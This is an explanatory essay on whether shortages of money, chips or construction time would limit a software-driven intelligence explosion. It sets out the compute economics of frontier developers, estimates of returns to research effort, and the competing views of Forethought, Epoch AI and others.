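# Whether capital constraints bind before or during a software-driven intelligence explosion

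## What the question asks about money, computing power and software

A software intelligence explosion would be a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI software, while the stock of computer hardware stayed the same. Researchers disagree about whether one is possible and, if so, what role money would play. The developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, now spend billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres, and the younger companies rely on investors for part of that money. A lack of capital may therefore slow AI progress. The open question is whether it would do so only until AI systems can do AI research themselves, or during the explosion as well.

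### How a developer makes and pays for a frontier model

A frontier model begins as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. During training, the developer runs the network on thousands of specialised chips and adjusts those values step by step until the network predicts its training data well. Most of that data is text from the internet. The developer then trains the model on demonstrations by human experts, and on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, where the developer reinforces the model's successful attempts. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a training run can take three months or more. Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, also requires chips. Engineers use "compute" to mean both the calculations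 and the chips, data centres and power needed to do them.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to publish its accounts in October 2026 before it could sell shares to the public. In the first half of that year it earned $16.3 billion in revenue, largely from businesses, and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, its biggest expense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. By November, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to 30 September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Many of these are compute commitments in the strict sense, meaning contracts to pay for future capacity whether or not the buyer uses it.

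Customers pay for some of this and investors for the rest. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 share sale and another $26 billion in a private placement, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Some investors are also suppliers. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of the money on their cloud services. A capital constraint is a limit on progress set by how much money a developer can raise or earn.

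### Four uses for the same chips

A developer uses its chips for four kinds of work. Training compute goes into the final training of a model that the developer releases or uses. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas, trial runs and any other training that does not end in a released model. Researchers usually test a new training method on small models first, with and without the change, because a full-scale trial would occupy hardware for weeks. Internal inference means running finished models inside the company to do research work, such as writing code for experiments. Serving compute runs models for customers and free users.

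Only serving customers brings in revenue directly. The other uses pay for themselves later, if the resulting models sell. All four draw on the same pool of compute. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article also calculates that serving customers took less than a third of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026. A developer can therefore get more research compute without buying chips by serving fewer customers, but it loses revenue by doing so.

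### Better software and more hardware

AI progress comes from hardware growth and software progress. Hardware growth means more or better chips. Software progress covers everything else: algorithms, data, code and the organisation of research. Chan and colleagues stress that a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

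Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure software progress by algorithmic efficiency, for which they write *A*. It is the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so if half the compute now suffices to match last year's model, *A* has doubled. As one rough gauge, they put the fall in what it takes to match GPT-2, a language model of 2019, at a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Multiplying *A* by training compute, *T*, gives effective compute:

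effective compute = *A* × *T*

In the simplest version of their model, capability depends only on this product. Tripling *A* on the same chips then improves an AI model as much as tripling the training compute without changing the algorithms.

The two factors have grown together. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that *A* has roughly tripled each year, though other estimates for the whole development process run as high as tenfold. The lower figure for *A* implies that effective compute has grown twelve- to fifteenfold a year. If hardware growth stopped and *A* kept its pace, effective compute would still triple every year. Much of the dispute is about whether *A* could keep its pace without hardware growth, since finding better algorithms takes experiments that run on chips.

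In the formula, an algorithmic gain is worth the same at every scale, but Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that gains have been larger in big training runs (about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale) than in small ones (about 1.5-fold). If some software improvements show their full value only in very large runs, a freeze on hardware would also hold back part of the growth in *A*. *A* also leaves out reductions in the computing power needed to run a finished model, which affect how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support.

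### What it means for a constraint to bind

A constraint binds if loosening it would immediately speed up progress. If a developer has cash but can't find chips to buy, the chip shortage binds. Its budget is limited but doesn't bind, because another billion dollars wouldn't help it today. More than one constraint can bind at the same time, if loosening any of them would help.

People often conflate three different limits when they talk about a "compute shortage". Money is the limit when chips and power are available but a developer cannot afford them. Physical supply is the limit when factories, power stations and building crews cannot meet demand. Construction time is a limit even when the developer has the money and materials, because a data centre cannot run computations until it is built.

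Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to separate limits on money from limits on supply. At the end of September the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Yet when demand exceeded its contracted capacity, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, spoke that month of a "huge shortage of the power and labour" behind AI, as Muppidi and Huang report. Both facts suggest that the limit was supply rather than money. But the purchase also shows that one company can use money to loosen a supply limit, by obtaining chips that somebody else would have used. The industry as a whole cannot do this, because the number of chips running in a given month is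 fixed and higher bids only change who uses them. A lack of money may therefore constrain one developer when it does not constrain the industry.

It takes time to turn money into computing power. Anthropic links its present capacity to purchases it made 12 to 18 months earlier, Tom's Hardware reports. Developers have to book much of their capacity before they know how much their customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A developer that is short of chips today may have been short of money a year ago, or merely cautious. In either case, spending extra money on a new data centre today would not relieve the shortage immediately. Delays are longer further back in the supply chain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that a new chip factory takes years to build.

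### The stock of hardware and the spending that enlarges it

Installed hardware is the stock of chips and data centres already running, whether the developer owns or rents them. Yearly spending on new hardware is a flow that adds to this stock. If investors refuse to fund further growth, the additions stop, but the existing chips keep working.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, an industry that starts with one million chips has 3.3 million after one year and nearly 11 million after two. If the money for expansion runs out at the end of the first year, the industry misses the growth to 11 million but keeps its 3.3 million chips.

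The answer depends on whether AI researchers can keep finding better algorithms with a fixed stock of chips, or need a larger stock for each round of improvements. A funding stop would end the explosion only in the second case.

Keeping the existing stock of hardware also costs money. Developers have to pay for electricity, chips age, and a developer that rents its hardware loses it if it stops paying. A mild capital constraint therefore stops installed hardware from growing, and a severe one can reduce how much of it a developer can use.

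### Full automation and the three periods

Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI systems can do all the work of human AI researchers at no greater cost. Cunningham and colleagues use nearly the same definition and add that a company might meet it and still employ people. Because of the cost condition, a system that matched a good researcher but needed chip time costing ten times that researcher's salary would not qualify.

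Cunningham and colleagues argue that full automation may not lead to an intelligence explosion if new ideas become harder to find or a scarce input holds research back. They are replying to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of *A* rises as *A* rises, even though inputs from outside the loop, such as human labour and training compute, stay fixed. This depends partly on the returns to research effort, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

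Writers also differ on how much acceleration counts as an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues mean years' worth of advances in months or less. Davidson and colleagues would also count a large jump in speed that does not build on itself, while Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time.

The path to an explosion has three periods: the time before automation, when people do most of the research; a transition, when AI systems do a growing share of it; and the explosion itself. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the transition starts when a 1% increase in the number of AI researchers speeds up progress more than a tenth as much as a 1% increase in the number of human researchers, and ends when that ratio passes nine-tenths. They concede that the cut-offs are arbitrary and think the transition could take anything from months to decades.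 Nobody has published that measurement, but Chan and colleagues cite a cruder one from Anthropic, whose AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people supervising only at a high level. On that evidence, the transition may already have begun.

Different payments matter in each period.

| Period | New data centres | Rent and power for installed hardware | Final training runs |
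|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | Developers sign contracts a year or more ahead of use and need investors' money for them | Due all the time; revenue covers a part | Each generation tends to need more compute than the last |
| Transition | Earlier orders arrive and their bills begin; new orders still add to the stock if the transition lasts years | Due on a larger stock, more of which runs AI researchers | Compete with experiments and internal inference for chips |
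| Explosion | New orders arrive too late to matter if the explosion takes months; old commitments still fall due | Due in full, or the developer loses the hardware | Have to fit on the hardware already in place |

Contracts carry money problems from one period into the next, because a developer that signs long-term contracts before automation secures hardware for later periods but also owes payments in those periods. In the version of Anthropic's filing that Infobae describes, commitments total $895.4 billion, of which about $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030 and the rest between 2031 and 2045. Neither the hardware nor the payments are certain, since about $213.8 billion of the total depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval.

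### Three positions and five points of disagreement

On the existing-hardware view, capital limits progress only until AI systems can do AI research, after which better algorithms raise capabilities on the chips already installed. On the continued-spending view, research still needs new hardware after it is automated, and therefore new money, so capital can also limit progress during the explosion. On the feedback view, better AI brings in revenue and investment, which buy compute and data that improve AI further, so money and software speed each other up in all three periods.

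The three views part on five points:

- What limits new models today: money, the supply of chips and power, or the time it takes to build.
- Experiment compute: how much faster research can go when the number of researchers multiplies and the chips for their experiments do not.
- The cost of running AI researchers: how much internal inference it takes to match a human research staff, and whether a developer can afford it.
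- The reallocation of installed hardware: how much research compute a developer gains by moving chips away from customers, and how long it can do without the revenue.
- The need for larger training runs: whether better algorithms yield more capable models on runs of the present size, or show their worth only in bigger and dearer ones.

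## The view that existing hardware is enough once AI does the research

On the existing-hardware view, a developer needs money only to buy the chips required to build AI systems that match human AI researchers. Those systems then improve the software so that the same chips can run more of them, or better ones. These improve the software again, and the cycle repeats. If each round takes less time than the one before, AI progress speeds up without any new chips, even if the developer can no longer raise money to expand.

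### An older argument about spare hardware

The idea dates back to at least 2010. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg examined a forecast, popular at the time, that processing power beyond that of a human brain would become cheap within a few decades and that software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades. They considered what would happen if software were the harder part. Sandberg gave their conclusion in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010): if a "singularity", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, happens at all, an early one is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one, because less hardware will have accumulated by then. Salamon (2011) similarly wrote that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time somebody writes it, there may be enough hardware to run AI systems at far more than human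 speed.

In 2010, supporters of this view expected the ordinary computer industry to provide the spare hardware, regardless of how much AI developers spent. Developers now buy chips for AI and keep them busy, so today's supporters point instead to the difference between the computing power needed to train a model and the computing power needed to run it.

### How AI researchers would multiply on the same chips

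Eth and Davidson set out the modern argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They point out that training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. A developer with enough chips to train a frontier model in 2025 could probably have then used them to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer already has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas frontier companies employ thousands.

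Both estimates assume that an expert-level AI researcher needs about as much computing power to run as a present-day model. Eth and Davidson concede that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect efficiency gains to remove this handicap soon afterwards.

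They illustrate the feedback loop with invented numbers. Suppose the installed hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and that two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so the second doubling takes more papers than the first. If it takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months. The doubling after that might take eighteen papers, which would take four researchers four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. Since the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the last.

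### The returns to research effort

Researchers express this condition through the returns to research effort, *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Let *S* be the level of software, measured so that doubling *S* is worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. This makes *S* broader than algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which counts only savings in training compute. The cumulative effort *E* needed to reach level *S* is then:

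*E* ∝ *S*^(1/*r*)

Each doubling of *S* multiplies cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling also needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI workforce is proportional to *S*, so it has doubled in the meantime. Dividing the extra effort by the extra labour gives the change in time:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

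When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. Doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for a 16-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 17.5 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 24 months |
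| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 31.7 months |

Taken literally, the first row leads to infinitely good software after about 29 months. That cannot happen, because there is a limit to what any program can do on a given set of chips. As software approaches that limit, *r* has to fall below 1 and eventually to zero, so the formula describes only the period before then.

Software progress can still be rapid for a while if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the jump in research labour has already cut the doubling time to one month when full automation arrives. With *r* at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from hardware and software combined. On these numbers, a developer that lost its funding for new chips just after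 full automation would hardly notice the difference in the first year.

### How researchers estimate *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson give a rough example for algorithms of all kinds. Median efficiency on large problems rose by 28% a year, while American employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees rose by about 7% a year, so *r* was about 4. They warn against relying on this figure and give more weight to a study of image recognition by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated a median *r* of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that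 solve logical satisfiability problems.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each of three subfields of AI research and obtained central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one lies wholly above 1, the threshold for acceleration. The estimates will be wrong if the counts leave out people in neighbouring fields who contributed to progress and whose numbers grew at a different rate. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize".

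All these figures come from a period when people did the research and the stock of chips kept growing. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden try to convert Epoch's figure of 1.4 into a value for AI researchers working on fixed hardware. They make five adjustments, most of them based on judgement.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
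|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency also yields more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example through better prompting and tools | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scale of hardware on which to find fresh algorithms | 1.7 |
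| Researchers use up many of the easier ideas before full automation, assumed to arrive around 2030 | 1.2 |

They treat any value between 0.4 and 3.6 as possible, which gives a probability of about 60% that *r* exceeds 1. That result depends heavily on the first adjustment, which doubles *r*; without it, the remaining steps would lead to about 0.6. An estimate in an appendix, based only on how efficiently a developer can run its models, puts *r* between 1 and 2 but omits the two reductions for fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson make a comparable reduction, from a range of 1 to 4 to a range of 0.5 to 2. Critics doubt that any such correction can undo the effect of measuring *r* while compute was growing.

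### How fast progress might become

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates. How quickly it does so also depends on how much a larger workforce helps at any one time. If *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles, the ratio between successive doubling times becomes:

2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

The earlier table assumed that *p* was 1, meaning that twice as many researchers work exactly twice as fast.

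Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get an *r* of about 1.4 and a *p* of 1.4, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from the recent doubling time of training efficiency, about 4.5 months, they find that the pace of progress increases tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. They say this holds only if *r* stays at that level and nothing else slows progress.

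A *p* of 1.4 is generous. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6, although Chan and colleagues note that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 0.3 because of this duplication and because research also needs chips for experiments. At that value, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 23%. Repeating the calculation with an *r* of 1.4 and a *p* of 0.3 gives about six years for the tenfold increase, during which software would have to improve roughly a trillionfold. The same returns to research effort can therefore produce a sudden explosion or a gradual acceleration, depending on *p*.

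Davidson and Houlden still expect rapid progress, because they add an initial jump that Chan and colleagues leave out. They suppose that full automation replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model suggested that this would make software progress 10 to 28 times faster. They chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They then ran many simulations, each with randomly drawn values for the initial jump, *r*, *p* and the room left for software to improve.

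The simulations give a roughly 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance of more than ten. A "year of progress" here includes the recent contribution of growing compute, which Davidson and Houlden put at half the total, so software alone would have to advance by six years' worth to produce three years of overall progress.

These probabilities depend heavily on the initial jump in the speed of software progress. If software progress became six times faster and stayed at that speed, a year would bring three years of overall progress. About 60% of the range that Davidson and Houlden assume for the jump lies above six. Ten years of overall progress in one year would take a twentyfold jump, and about 17% of the range lies above that. The feedback loop hardly changes the odds, because cases in which progress speeds up further balance those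 in which it slows down. A reader could therefore doubt the feedback loop and still reach nearly the same forecast for the first year, but not if they think fixed experiment compute would limit the jump to a factor of two or three.

All these models assume that compute is fixed. They show how fast software could improve if research can continue without more chips, but not whether it can. Chan and colleagues leave limits on compute and data out of their calculation for simplicity. Davidson and Houlden include a fixed stock of compute for experiments, but in their equations enough extra labour can always make up for this limit. Supporters of this view mainly reply that better software reduces the compute needed for each experiment and training run, so the same chips can do more of both.

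Gains in software efficiency would eventually run out. Davidson and Houlden guess that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion (10^6 to 10^16) after full automation. They base this partly on a comparison with human learning. A person becomes an expert with roughly 10^24 brain operations over a lifetime, whereas they assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take 10^28 operations. Once these gains were exhausted, a developer would again need more hardware, and the money to buy it, to make further progress.

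### A race against the end of spending growth

If this view is right, developers have to reach full automation before they run out of ways to increase their spending, which may happen around 2030. Each generation of models has cost roughly ten times as much to train as the last. In early 2025, a $10 billion training run looked likely by about 2028, and the largest technology companies could pay for it out of their profits. Another tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions of dollars. The one after that would take trillions, which would require an AI industry that already earned such sums or a government that made AI a top military priority.

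Other inputs would run short at about the same time. If chips kept selling at the rate of early 2025, AI would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, could have made five times as many of them fairly comfortably, but a fiftyfold increase would be very hard. The supply of human researchers is limited too. OpenAI's staff grew from about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and a company cannot keep growing tenfold every four years. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by only 50% a year, instead of fourfold and threefold as in recent years, a gain that now takes one year would take about three. AI would therefore either take over much of the research by the early 2030s or improve much more slowly from then on.

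Investors have since funded more than that estimate assumed, and Anthropic's commitments alone come to about $900 billion. *But won’t we run out of data*, a short online answer to doubts about continued AI progress, argues that funding will probably not run out. Earlier "AI winters", when funding for the field collapsed, came when governments paid for most research and lost patience with the results. Private investors and paying customers now support the field. That is a good reason not to expect another collapse, but spending would also stop growing if funding levelled off, and revenue would have to grow extremely fast to prevent that.

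Suppose growth in funding stops when AI can do most of the research but not all of it. Chips that developers had already ordered would keep arriving for a year or more, and that might be enough for a developer to reach full automation. If not, progress would again depend on human researchers, whose number does not grow as the software improves. With a constant staff, each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as long as the last. An *r* of 1.5 would produce an explosion under full automation, but with a constant human staff, a first doubling of six months would be followed by doublings of 9.5, 15 and 24 months.

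The time needed to reach full automation then depends heavily on the size of the shortfall. A developer would need about two and a half years if its software had to become eight times better, and nearly thirteen years if it had to become 64 times better. Partly automated research would shorten both periods, perhaps by a lot.

A delay could also weaken the explosion that followed. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as researchers use up the easier improvements, so *r* is less likely to be above 1 if full automation comes later. In Shulman and Sandberg's argument, a delay allows more hardware to accumulate, but a delay caused by a funding stop would not. A halt in funding shortly before full automation could therefore prevent an intelligence explosion. The same halt a year later might make little difference if the developer could still pay for the chips it was already using.

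## The view that progress keeps depending on new spending

Sceptics doubt that a developer could lose its funding just after full automation with little effect on its progress. In their view, software has improved quickly because researchers have had more hardware every year. If the stock of chips stopped growing, software progress would slow too, even with an unlimited number of AI researchers, so a developer would still need new money during an intelligence explosion.

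### Why more researchers may not be enough

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They accept that a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. But AI research also needs data from experiments, and experiments need chips. They point out that, among kinds of software, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that compute matters, but concede that they cannot tell from it how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

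If extra researchers could not make up for limited hardware, software progress would speed up only until the installed chips held it back. Companies would then have to make and install more chips. Erdil and Barnett think AI could speed up that work too, but only once companies had deployed it throughout the chip supply chain and probably across much of the economy.

AI researchers would also design better experiments and so waste less compute than people do, but sceptics argue that this would speed up progress only for a while. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows once a developer is using its chips as well as it can. Tom Davidson, who defends the existing-hardware view, sets out this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

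Erdil and Barnett also argue from past automation, noting that programming libraries, and later AI coding tools, took over part of researchers' work without making science dramatically faster. This evidence is now dated, because AI systems wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to Chan and colleagues. They judge that the resulting productivity gains are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

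In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, reaches a similar conclusion from the daily practice of research. Researchers look through data, build intuitions and start risky training runs on a hunch. While building the Tülu 3 models, his team found by luck that a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also improved performance in mathematics. He doubts that AI systems trained to raise a score would have that kind of judgement. He also considers progress "too correlated with increased compute" to become a self-sustaining loop.

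One reader objected that the forecasts Lambert criticises already assume AI systems that outperform people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. The objection answers his point about judgement but not his point about compute.

Lambert suggests watching the share of compute that companies spend on research, which should fall as they serve more customers if he is right. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 do not yet show such a fall, but half a year of figures from one company is weak evidence about a trend.

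### One record, two explanations

The correlation with compute is hard to interpret, partly because nobody can observe software progress directly. Researchers usually estimate how much the growth in training compute alone should have improved models, and attribute the rest of the improvement to software. Suppose a company trains a model with ten times as much compute as it used two years earlier, and the old methods would have needed ninety times the earlier amount for the same result. The remaining factor of nine counts as software progress, or threefold a year.

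That remainder also contains every error in the other figures. Anson Ho gives an extreme example in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a rival company's model, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, software would improve 244-millionfold in a year. The comparison may show only that one company had better methods than the other. Lambert reports that companies pay for training data that looks almost identical to popular tests, so test scores can rise faster than general ability. With these problems, the error ranges of published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

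Even a perfect measurement of software progress would not show what caused it, because research staff and computing power have grown together. If a hypothetical company doubled both every year and its software efficiency also doubled, those figures would not show how much of the gain came from each.

| Year | Researchers | Chips for experiments | Software efficiency at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
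| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 400 | 4,000 | 8 |
| 4 | 800 | 8,000 | 16 |

Two explanations fit the table perfectly. In the first, research effort produced the gains. Each doubling took twice as many years of researchers' work as the last, and the company happened to have plenty of chips. In the second, growing compute made the gains possible. Each doubling took twice as much chip time as the last, and the company happened to have plenty of researchers.

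Now suppose that spending on chips stops after the fourth year, just as AI systems take over the research and do the work of 16,000 people. The AI workforce doubles each time software efficiency doubles.

| Doubling after spending stops | If research effort drives progress | If compute drives progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 weeks | 2 years |
| Second | 5 weeks | 4 years |
| Third | 5 weeks | 8 years |

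If progress depends on research effort, the next doubling takes 1,600 researcher-years, which the AI workforce finishes in a tenth of a year. If progress depends on compute, the doubling takes 16,000 chip-years, so 8,000 chips need two years, regardless of the number of researchers.

If spending and hiring both stopped before automation, the two explanations would give the same forecast. The company's 800 researchers would need two years for the next doubling and four for the one after, as in the last column. The slowdown would therefore not show which explanation was right.

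The figures for OpenAI are ambiguous in the same way. Ho and Whitfill estimate that each year between 2022 and 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field improved threefold. If the growth in staff explains all of the improvement, the returns to research effort, *r*, are about 1.3, which is enough for acceleration. But Ho and Whitfill guess that compute took about two-thirds of research spending, and therefore give it two-thirds of the weight. Total research input then grew about as fast as software efficiency. On fixed hardware, only labour, which has the remaining third of the weight, could keep growing, so *r* falls to about 0.3 and progress fades. This calculation assumes that extra labour can make up for some of the missing compute. If it could not do so indefinitely, a fixed stock of chips would rule out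 a lasting acceleration whatever the value of *r*.

### How Ho's evidence cuts both ways

Ho's essay complicates the sceptical case because some of its evidence favours an explosion. His best guess is that software progress cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Some earlier estimates of *r* assumed a threefold rate. Faster progress from the same research effort means higher returns, so Ho expects the correction to raise *r* several-fold. But *r* is measured in doublings, so going from threefold to tenfold raises it only about twofold.

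At the tenfold rate, OpenAI's *r* is 2.7 if staff gets all the weight and 0.7 if compute gets two-thirds of it. The second figure reaches 1 only if software improves about thirtyfold a year, which is still within Ho's range. Doubling *r*, as Davidson and Houlden do to allow for more capable models, would raise 0.7 to 1.3. The higher estimate of software progress therefore weakens the sceptics' case considerably, even if compute matters a great deal.

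Ho then asks whether researchers could have invented that much. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, yet their algorithms do not look that different. Part of the gain may come from a few algorithms that help more in larger training runs, in which case growth in training compute produced some of what looks like software progress. Models of a software intelligence explosion leave this out and so overestimate how much research effort contributes.

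Better data may explain even more. Developers used to train models on raw text from the web, but they now filter it heavily and add material written by other models. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which somebody had to pay for first. Distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper, but it does not by itself let a developer go beyond the best model it has already trained.

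It is unclear whether progress through better data would need more money. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill wrote that an explosion might look less likely if most software progress came from data. In 2026, Ho suggested that developers might avoid needing larger training runs by building better practice tasks for their models. He noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason.

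A shortage of capital could slow progress even at a developer with plenty of chips if new data keeps requiring human experts. Developers already spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of over $1 billion. If AI systems can write the tasks and check the answers themselves, the developer needs little beyond its installed hardware. This already works in mathematics and programming, but Chan and colleagues think some other fields, such as biology, might have to rely more on slower and costlier feedback from the real world.

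Given all this, Ho now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he once did, though he does not think limits on compute rule it out. In a later exchange with a reader of Epoch AI's newsletter, he said that compute does limit progress and that the question is how much.

### Why each step would need new money

If compute drives progress, the hypothetical company must buy more chips just to keep up its old pace. The next doubling takes 16,000 chip-years, so finishing it in a year means expanding from 8,000 chips to 16,000. Finishing it in six months takes 32,000 chips, and finishing the following doubling in another six months takes 64,000. A faster explosion would therefore require faster growth in spending.

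A developer would need most of that money long before it could sell the better models, because it would have to order chips first and new capacity can take a year or more to arrive. As it does today, it would have to rely on savings, profits from older models or investors willing to pay in advance. If the money ran out, its AI researchers would keep working, but they would produce ideas faster than the developer could test them.

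If factories were already selling every chip they could make, progress would slow in the same way, but the cause would be a shortage of chips rather than capital.

### The defenders' reply and what would settle the matter

Davidson answers the measurement problem with other historical evidence. Some sceptics think progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs, because results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Over the past ten years, the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If the largest run grew a thousandfold, for example, while total compute grew a hundredfold, the world could run only a tenth as many experiments close to the size of the largest run. Davidson argues that if such experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed, and it did not.

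This is good evidence against one version of the compute explanation, but it doesn't rule out others. Total compute still grew, so researchers could run more and more experiments of any fixed size. Larger training runs may also have directly produced some of the measured gains, as Ho suspects. And Ho and Whitfill think the evidence that software has improved at a constant rate is quite weak, so a slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

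Forethought also relies on experiments needing less compute as algorithms improve. But this was already happening during the period the historical data covers. If the invented company could run twice as many experiments per chip each time its efficiency doubled, the number of experiments it needed for each improvement must have quadrupled every year instead of doubling. With a fixed stock of chips, the forecast is still that successive improvements take two years, then four, then eight. To beat that forecast, AI researchers would have to reduce the compute needed for useful experiments faster than human researchers have. Davidson thinks they could, for example by learning more from small trials and stopping unpromising ones early.

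The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Ho puts the chance of a similar improvement in software at about 15%. Both would consider a smaller acceleration more likely.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need cases in which staff and compute change independently. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Teams with few chips should find nearly as many improvements as equally skilled teams with many if effort drives progress, but their output should fall roughly in line with their budgets if compute drives it. It would be difficult to check whether the improvements also work in the largest models, because only a handful of companies can afford training runs of that size.

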